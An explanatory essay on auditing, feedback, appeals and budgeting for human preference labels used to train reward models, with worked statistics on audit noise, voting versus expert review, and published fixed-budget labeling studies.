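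The closest study, *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025), reports a year of fieldwork at IBM. Annotators wrote questions for a chatbot that answers from documents, found relevant passages and corrected its answers. Seven internal annotators could message the researchers and get personal replies. Forty external ones worked for an outside company, whose representative met the researchers weekly and decided how to relay their feedback to the annotators.

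After a pilot, the researchers told both groups that their conversations were too easy for the chatbot. The table gives averages per conversation before and after that feedback.

| | Pilot: direct contact | Pilot: relayed | Main task: direct contact | Main task: relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 3.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 4.2 |
| Corrected answers | 1.5 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.0 | 4.5 | 17.1 | 7.3 |

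The groups started out similar and then diverged, so an initial difference in skill is a less likely explanation. However, much of the gap comes from length. Annotators with direct contact found about 2.3 different passages per turn, compared with 1.7 for the others.

Besides direct contact, the two groups differed in pay: internal annotators earned an hourly wage, while external ones earned money only for accepted conversations. Internal annotators spent 60 to 75 minutes on a conversation, compared with 30 to 45 for external ones. Most internal annotators also had at least five years' experience, while most of the external ones who answered a survey had less than three. In a later review, 87% of internal conversations and 69% of external ones passed, but the internal annotators were the reviewers.

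Rosenthal and colleagues state that this was not a controlled study. Its results suggest that direct contact may help on complicated work, but a team that adopts only the messaging and keeps paying by the piece may not see the same gain.

A large vendor could provide the missing evidence by randomly choosing which raters receive corrected labels and the reasons for them. It would audit the other raters in the same way but wait a month before sending them any feedback. A reviewer who didn't know which group each rater was in would then judge both groups' labels on new comparisons.

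### Bad luck that looks like decline

Audit scores can mislead raters even when every correction is right. Suppose Marta audits ten labels from each rater every week and applies this rule: a rater with two or more misses has declined. For a rater whose true accuracy is still 90%, the chance of triggering the rule is one minus the chances of no misses and exactly one:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 1 − 0.349 − 0.387 ≈ 0.264.

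So a rater who hasn't changed at all has a 26% chance of appearing to decline in any given week.

The next week's scores can also mislead Marta. If she warns a rater with two misses and the rater ignores her, the rater still has a 74% chance of fewer than two misses next time, in which case she will think the warning worked. If she praises a rater for a perfect ten, there is a 65% chance that the next score will be lower. After a few months she could believe that criticism helps and praise makes people careless.

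Pooling eight weeks of audits, as suggested earlier, gives her a better rule.

| Rule for "declined" | Wrongly flags a rater still at 90% | Catches a rater who has fallen to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more misses in 10 labels | 26% | 62% |
| 13 or more misses in 80 labels | 5% | 84% |

Marta can tell Priya about the wrong dose the same day, because she can confirm it from the leaflet, whatever Priya's average is. The eight-week wait applies to judgments about Priya's general accuracy, which Marta should hold back until she has enough labels to support them.

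Raters can overreact to corrections too. After two notes about overlong answers, a rater might start choosing the shorter answer everywhere, even on medical questions where the guidelines ask for all the options. A note should therefore include when its rule doesn't apply.

### Learning to please the auditor

Raters who know that audits affect their pay have reason to seek a good audit score, and they have easier ways to get one than judging better.

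One way raters can improve their audit results is by learning to predict the choices of Marta, the auditor. If she favors short answers on close calls, raters who notice will agree with her more often, and her audits will show an improvement. The team can test for this by having a second reviewer, who never sends feedback, label some of the same comparisons without seeing the raters' labels. If the raters' agreement with Marta rises but their agreement with the second reviewer doesn't, they have probably learned her habits.

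Raters can also raise their measured accuracy by avoiding hard comparisons. Suppose a rater is right on 95% of easy comparisons and 70% of hard ones, and one in five is hard. The rater's overall accuracy is 90%. Skipping every hard comparison raises it to 95% without improving the rater's judgment, and someone else has to label the skipped comparisons. Raters can also avoid a hard choice by calling a tie. Marta should track skips and ties, and compare raters on similar comparisons.

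When auditors grade written explanations, raters have a third way to improve their grades, which is to learn what a good explanation sounds like. Auditors graded explanations for Community Alignment, and people who failed repeatedly were removed. An explanation such as "B is more accurate and better suited to the user's needs" would fit thousands of comparisons. An auditor can instead ask for the exact sentence that decided the choice and check whether it supports the label.

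Tying feedback to status or pay also makes it harder to isolate the effect of the feedback. *Crowd Guilds* reports a two-week experiment with 300 Mechanical Turk workers in two groups, both of which assessed their peers' work. In only one group, those assessments set workers' levels and were returned to them as feedback. Any difference between the groups could come from the feedback, the levels or both.

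### Appeals

Priya needs a way to dispute a correction, because Marta makes mistakes too. In the earlier example, an auditor and a rater who were each right 90% of the time disagreed on 18% of comparisons. If Marta corrected Priya in all of those cases, half of her corrections would teach Priya something false. Even if Marta were right 95% of the time, about a third of her corrections would be wrong.

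In a workable appeal, Priya writes one or two sentences explaining her choice. A second reviewer then works in the same two steps as an adjudicator, judging the comparison before reading her reason. There should be three possible rulings:

1. The correction stands, and the miss counts.
2. The original label stands, and the miss disappears from Priya's record.
3. The guidelines don't settle the comparison, so the miss doesn't count and the question goes to whoever writes them.

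The necklace comparison belongs under the third ruling. If the form offered only the first two, the second reviewer would have to say that either Priya or Marta was wrong about a matter of taste.

If the second reviewer is also right 90% of the time on comparisons with a right answer, and Priya appeals every correction, the share of corrections that are wrong falls from half to a tenth. In practice she won't appeal them all, because she may not notice that Marta is wrong or may worry about annoying the person who controls her work. A low number of appeals therefore doesn't prove that the corrections are good, so the team should also send the second reviewer a random sample of corrections that nobody appealed. It shouldn't charge raters for the time an appeal takes or withhold work while they wait.

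### Feedback to the people who write the guidelines

If four of the six errors Marta found came from different raters misreading the same sentence in the guidelines, rewriting that sentence is more important than correcting the raters. Sending each of them a private note would leave the sentence unchanged, and other raters could misread it too.

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit designed to find such sentences. It was written for language models that label text, and uses these steps:

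1. Find the labels with the most errors.
2. See which labels the annotator confuses with each other.
3. Have people decide whether each error comes from the annotator, the instructions or the reference label.
4. Rewrite the faulty instruction.
5. Test the new version on items that played no part in the rewrite.

In both applications, the rewrites reduced the errors they targeted. Some helped only the model that had made the errors, but others helped different models too. Rewording may help human raters less, because a model depends heavily on the written text, whereas raters may have learned the unwritten rule from a colleague.

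Raters can also report a fault before it spoils many labels. At IBM, the internal annotators often told Rosenthal and colleagues about problems that later appeared in the external annotators' conversations. The researchers used those comments to improve the external group's guidelines and video tutorials. The external annotators never sent them comments on the tutorials and could ask questions only through the company's representative.

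A team that uses a vendor can avoid losing those comments by adding an "unclear rule" button to the labeling form, with space to name the sentence and explain the problem. Reports should go straight to the guideline author, and raters should be able to see what happened to their reports. Marta could then group the reports, successful appeals and audit errors by guideline sentence, and start with the sentence that has confused the most people.

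## What each review layer costs and what else the money would buy

Marta spends her week on audits, rulings, feedback notes and meetings, and the team could spend her pay on more first labels instead. To compare the two options, the team needs to know what each review layer costs and estimate how many labels it improves.

### Pay and throughput

Published prices for one comparison differ by a factor of up to 50. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that each labeled pair cost $0.10 to $0.70. Labeling a pair took between ten seconds and five minutes, so if the five-minute pairs were the $0.70 ones, an hour of labeling cost $8.40. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of $2 to $5 per human comparison, with three annotators per pair, and about a tenth of that for a language model's judgment. If the human price covers all three annotators, each label costs $0.67 to $1.67,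 the low end of which falls within Skywork's range.

The guide also recommends discarding pairs on which fewer than 70% of annotators agree. With three annotators, a two-to-one split is only 67% agreement, so only unanimous pairs are kept. Three independent raters who are each right 75% of the time are unanimous on about 44% of pairs, so a team following this advice would discard more than half of the pairs it had paid for. The remaining labels would be right 96% of the time, but the team should budget $4.57 to $11.43 for each one, more than twice the listed price.

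On the CHEEMS project, raters averaged about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes each. Ranking three responses settles three pairs, so each pair took about four minutes. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, that is $1 per pair. The Google rater who had 15 minutes for each task would cost $3.75 per task at the same wage.

These prices exclude expert reviewers, who usually earn more per hour and may also take longer. If Marta earns $30 an hour and needs ten minutes to judge a comparison from scratch, each of her judgments costs $5, five times as much as a rater's.

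### The cost of a finished label

A team can add up its layers with this formula:

cost per finished label = (k × L + a × A + d × J) / (1 − r) + S / N.

Here k is the average number of first labels per comparison, and L is the price of each. Reviewers audit a share a of the labels at a price of A each, and a share d of the comparisons goes to an adjudicator at a price of J each. The client rejects a share r of the batches. Dividing by 1 − r assumes that the team redoes a rejected batch completely and that the new version is just as likely to be rejected. S is the cost of calibration sessions over a period, and N is the number of labels the team finishes in that period.

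Suppose 400 of Marta's 2,000 weekly comparisons get a second rater, and the two raters disagree on 100 of them. Marta settles those 100 and audits another 100. The client rejects one batch in 20, and each of the nine team members spends an average of one hour a week in calibration sessions.

| Layer | Weekly amount | Cents per finished label |
|---|---|---|
| First labels | 2,400 at $1 | 120.0 |
| Audit | 100 at $5 | 25.0 |
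| Adjudication | 100 at $5 | 25.0 |
| Rework | One batch in 20 | 8.9 |
| Calibration sessions | $150 | 7.5 |
| Total | | 186.4 |

The batch costs about $3,730. Without second labels or any review, the same money would buy about 3,730 comparisons instead of 2,000.

The price of a check depends heavily on whether the reviewer sees the label first. In CHEEMS, two raters judge every prompt and two teams each check 30% of the labels, so the cost per prompt before escalation and rework is 2L + 0.6A. At Marta's prices, that is $5.00 if the checkers judge from scratch, or $2.60 if they spend two minutes confirming a label they can see. However, a reviewer who sees the label is also more likely to approve a mistake.

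### What it costs to remove one error

Marta's random audit costs $500 and finds six wrong labels, or about $83 per correction. In the earlier example of model review, 40 of the 100 labels the model picked were wrong, so the same $500 corrects 40 labels at $12.50 each, not counting the cost of running the model.

Adding a second rater for every comparison falls in between. The extra labels cost $2,000. If each rater is wrong 6% of the time, the two disagree on about 226 comparisons, which cost another $1,128 to adjudicate. If Marta settles them all correctly, she fixes 113 errors, at a combined cost of about $28 per error.

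Random auditing is therefore an expensive way to correct labels. It is worth paying for because it measures the error rate and shows what raters need to learn. If feedback from the audit cut errors by 2.7 percentage points, the median gain in the trials with health professionals, it would prevent 54 errors a week. Counting the six errors that Marta corrects directly, the audit would cost about $8 per error prevented or corrected. Raters who are already accurate may improve less.

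Calibration sessions cost $150 a week, so they need to prevent only 12 errors a week to match the cost per error of model-flagged corrections. That would lower the error rate from 6.0% to 5.4%. Marta would need to repeat a test on fresh comparisons over several sessions to detect a change that small.

### More votes or an expert

The following example uses less accurate raters, because extra judgments matter more when first labels are often wrong. Each rater is right 75% of the time and costs 1 unit, while an expert is right 90% of the time and costs 5. All errors are independent, and every comparison has a right answer.

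| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 75.0% | 1 |
| Three votes | 84.4% | 3 |
| Two votes, and a third only after a split | 84.4% | 2.375 |
| Five votes | 89.6% | 5 |
| Up to five votes, stopping once three match | 89.6% | 3.77 |
| Two raters, with an expert on splits | 90.0% | 3.875 |
| An expert on everything | 90.0% | 5 |
| Up to seven votes, stopping once four match | 92.9% | 5.16 |

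Since two such raters split on 37.5% of comparisons, a third vote on those alone costs 0.375 on average, and an expert costs 1.875.

The expert option costs 3.875 per comparison, against 5 for always buying five votes. But the team can stop buying votes once three match, because the rest can't change the majority. The first three votes match in 43.75% of comparisons and the fourth settles another 35.2%, which lowers the average cost of voting to 3.77. The two methods are then nearly equal, with the expert adding 0.4 points of accuracy for an extra 0.1 in cost. Stopping early means waiting for some votes before ordering others, which may be awkward under a tight deadline.

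The expert also never sees the comparisons that both raters get wrong, which make up 10% of those they agree on and 6.25% of the batch. Even a perfect expert could therefore raise the batch's accuracy to at most 93.75%.

#### Where the ranking changes

The two methods are so close that small changes in the assumptions determine which is better. The vote column in the table always uses early stopping.

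| What changes | Two raters, expert on splits | Up to five votes | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0% for 3.88 | 89.6% for 3.77 | Nearly equal |
| Expert right 80% of the time | 86.3% for 3.88 | 89.6% for 3.77 | Votes |
| Expert right 98% of the time | 93.0% for 3.88 | 89.6% for 3.77 | Expert |
| Expert costs 3 | 90.0% for 3.13 | 89.6% for 3.77 | Expert |
| Expert costs 10 | 90.0% for 5.75 | 89.6% for 3.77 | Votes |
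| Raters right 60% of the time | 79.2% for 4.40 | 68.3% for 4.07 | Expert |
| Raters share a blind spot | 88.2% for 3.65 | 86.4% for 3.66 | Expert |

The expert has to be right on at least 89% of the splits to match five votes, and has to cost less than about 4.7 to be cheaper. Splits are probably harder than average, so an expert may well fall short of 89%. But extra raters would also do worse on hard comparisons, which the table doesn't account for.

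The last row uses the earlier example, in which a tenth of the comparisons include a polished false answer that most raters prefer. The expert is right 90% of the time on both these comparisons and the rest. The expert method and five votes cost almost the same, and the expert method is less than two points more accurate over the whole batch. On the comparisons with polished false answers, though, the expert method gets 47% right and five votes get 16%. A developer worried about false medical claims should care more about that gap than about the average.

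With weak raters, paying the expert to judge everything is the best buy of all, at 90% for 5.

Sometimes one good rater is a better buy than either method. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) work out when the majority vote of three people with unequal skill is more accurate than the best of them alone. If Dan is right 85% of the time, Priya 75% and Tom 65%, their majority is right 84.9% of the time. The team would do as well at a third of the price by giving every comparison to Dan, provided its audits are large enough to show that he is the best.

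### Fixed budgets outside preference labeling

For 387.5 units of money, a team can buy 100 comparisons labeled by two raters and an expert, about 90 right and 10 wrong. The same money would buy 387 comparisons with one label each, about 290 right and 97 wrong. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which set trains the better model. Several researchers have compared results under a fixed labeling budget, but mostly on tasks other than preference labeling.

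#### When the item itself costs money

Sheng and colleagues used 12 datasets with two possible labels, including one of mushrooms labeled edible or poisonous. They hid the true labels, generated noisy ones at a chosen accuracy, trained decision trees on them, and tested the trees against the true labels. Labeling an item again sometimes improved the model more than labeling a new one. Relabeling helped most when labels were noisy or when the items cost money. Choosing which items to relabel generally worked better than relabeling everything.

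In preference labeling, each item is a prompt with two responses. If the team already has plenty of items and each label costs 1, a budget of 105 covers 105 comparisons with one label each or 35 with three. If a specialist has to write each prompt, and the item costs 4 before anyone labels it, the same budget covers 21 comparisons with one label or 15 with three. In that case, tripling the labels per comparison reduces the number of comparisons by less than a third instead of two thirds.

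#### When labeling once is enough

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, assume that unlabeled items are free. They prove that with two possible labels, equally good workers and a large enough budget, one label per item is the best choice if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. The proof applies to their own training method, which trains a model on the raw labels, estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker agrees with the model, then retrains the model with more weight on the reliable workers.

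In their experiments, one label per image was the best use of a fixed budget even with much worse workers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, this held when about one in five simulated workers was always right and the rest guessed. Single labels were also best on ImageNet, with simulated workers and 1.2 million labels, and on MS-COCO, with a budget of 35,000 labels from real crowd workers.

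The benefit of repeat labels depends partly on the method, though. Results on CIFAR-10 improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five with a Dawid–Skene approach, which needs several labels per item to judge a worker. A team that can't identify its careless raters has more reason to pay for repeat labels.

#### The 12,000-label experiment

In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) gave every method a budget of 12,000 labels, drawn from existing datasets with several labels per item. They trained language models much smaller than today's. The table shows average scores across those models.

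| Use of the budget | Offensive language | Sentence logic | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 items, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| 4,000 items, three labels each | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| 10,000 items, with 1,000 suspicious ones labeled twice more | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |

Labeling every item three times lost 1.1 to 1.8 points and came last on every task with every model, because the better labels never made up for having a third as many items.

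The third row shows the best of four ways to choose items for relabeling. Chen and colleagues trained a model on the first 10,000 labels, selected the items whose labels were hardest for it to fit, and settled each one by a majority of three. The gains over single labels were only 0.1 to 0.7 points. Repeated training runs varied by about 0.5 points on the first two tasks, 1.5 on sentiment and 4.5 on question answering, so the gains could easily be noise. A comparison with relabeling random items gives better evidence for targeting. On sentiment, one model scored 55.8 with random relabeling and 57.4 with targeted relabeling.

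In a further test on sentiment, the best split spent two-thirds of the budget on 8,000 first labels and the remaining third on two more labels for each of 2,000 suspicious items. This modestly supports the idea that a preference team should hold back some money until a model has flagged the labels that look doubtful.

#### Spreading labels across items

In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) tried to predict how annotators would label the emotions in the next line of a recorded or written conversation. They compared spreading labels evenly across lines with giving three labels to some lines and none to others. Even spreading gave better predictions in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and clearly better ones in 14.

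They also measured how much earlier labels help predict another annotator's label for the same line. The second label helped only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Both results favor labeling more items over adding labels to each one, but the first result is less relevant to preference training, where an unlabeled comparison is left out and no one has to predict its label.

*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) reports a similar pattern for search engines. With the same number of relevance labels, they ranked good results higher when trained on more queries with one relevant passage each than on fewer queries with several.

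The value of repeated labels is harder to predict when the labels are more complicated. In *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?*, Tschirschwitz, Benz and colleagues (2023) tested repeated labels for finding objects in images, where annotators can disagree about an object's position as well as its name. Whether the repeats were worth the money depended on the dataset, the annotators' consistency and the budget.

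### Results from preference data

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, includes the most direct test on preferences. Three annotators judged which response in each pair was more engaging. The researchers then trained reward models on three versions of these labels and tested them on held-out pairs. One kind of reward model scored each response separately, and the other judged the two together.

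| Training labels | Separate scores: single-label test | Separate scores: unanimous test | Judged together: single-label test | Judged together: unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Only unanimous pairs | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels for every pair | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

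On the unanimous test pairs, reward models trained on one random label per pair did about as well as those trained on the other versions, which needed three labels per pair. The experiment didn't hold the budget fixed. With the same budget, a team buying single labels could have covered three times as many pairs and might have done even better. The researchers limit the result to engagement, which is a matter of taste, and suggest that factual work may need stricter agreement.

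More preference data doesn't help if its labels are poor. The Skywork project added 12 million unreviewed pairs to its starting set and gained almost nothing. After curation, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on just 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of a 16-million-pair mixture, beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The pairs came from many public datasets of uneven quality, so this isn't evidence against buying more labels from competent raters. Full human verification cost less than $350,000, since it covered fewer than 500,000 pairs at no more than $0.70 each.

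The team could also spend the money on choosing better pairs to compare. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) finds that under a tight budget, a method for choosing which items to compare gets more information per label than picking pairs at random. When the team can already predict the winner with 90% confidence, the label carries less than half as much information as one for a toss-up. But some toss-ups are like the necklace comparison, where another label records one more person's taste.

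*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) considers training pairs whose preferred response is the best of N candidates. It recommends a larger N when human labels are scarce, and a smaller N with more pairs when a model can label cheaply. However, it underestimates the extra work because it gives the number of comparisons needed to find the best response as log₂ N, which is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Finding the best of eight responses takes three rounds and seven comparisons, which would cost $7 at Marta's prices.

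### Why test sets deserve more review

In *CharacterFlywheel*, training raised the accuracy of reward models that scored responses separately by about four points on test pairs with unanimous labels, but by at most 1.2 points on pairs with a single label. A developer with only the single-label tests might have concluded that the training had failed.

Random errors in test labels hide improvements in a predictable way. If each test label is right with probability t, and its errors have nothing to do with the models', a true gain of g points appears as

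(2t − 1) × g.

A four-point gain looks like two points when the labels are 75% accurate and 3.2 points when they are 90% accurate. Unanimous pairs are also easier than average, which probably explains some of the difference in *CharacterFlywheel*. A test made only of unanimous pairs is a poor measure of how a model handles contested ones.

Random errors alone don't justify paying for an expert, though. To detect the same gain as reliably as with perfect labels, a team needs 1 / (2t − 1)² times as many comparisons, where t is label accuracy. That means four times as many at 75% accuracy and about 1.6 times as many at 90%. If one label costs 1 unit, four single-label comparisons cost 4 units, while 1.6 comparisons with two raters and an expert on splits cost about 6. Single labels are therefore cheaper if new test comparisons are free.

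Mistakes that raters share are a much stronger reason for expert review, because adding more comparisons doesn't remove them. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 comparisons in a test set include a polished false answer. One reward model always scores the false answer lower than the alternative, another always scores it higher, and the two do equally well on the other 1,800.

| How the team labels the test set | Correct labels on the 200 | Model that appears better |
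|---|---|---|
| Five votes | 33 | Careless, by 6.7 points |
| Two raters, expert on splits | 94 | Careless, by 0.6 points |
| Expert on everything | 180 | Careful, by 8.0 points |

Both raters prefer the false answer in about half of the 200 comparisons, so an expert who reviews only their disagreements will miss these errors. For a test set, the expert should also judge the comparisons on which the raters agree.

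Shared mistakes also do harm in training data, because the reward model learns to repeat them. A team with a sound test set can discover this and pay to fix the training labels. But if the test set contains the same mistakes, the team will choose the model that repeats them and believe the model has improved.

Careful test labels are affordable because test sets are small and teams use them repeatedly. Raising the price per label from 1 to 5 for 2,000 test labels adds 8,000 to the budget. That is an 8% increase for a team with 100,000 single training labels. Getting an expert's judgment on every training comparison would add 400%.

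Some projects already spend more on each test item. In VinDr-CXR, a set of chest X-rays, three radiologists labeled each training image and five labeled each test image. Tschirschwitz and colleagues likewise had five experts annotate each of 200 test images of historical documents.

A developer that only wants to know which of two reward models is better can save money by sending an expert just the comparisons where the models disagree, since the others can't change which model leads. If the models disagree on 300 of 2,000 comparisons, the expert's work costs $1,500 instead of $10,000. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* when testing systems that rank search results. They paid 46 contractors with relevant degrees for 7,080 grades on 2,268 documents, about three per document. Most of the grading went to cases where two scoring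 methods favored different systems, and the rest to cases where both methods favored the same system.
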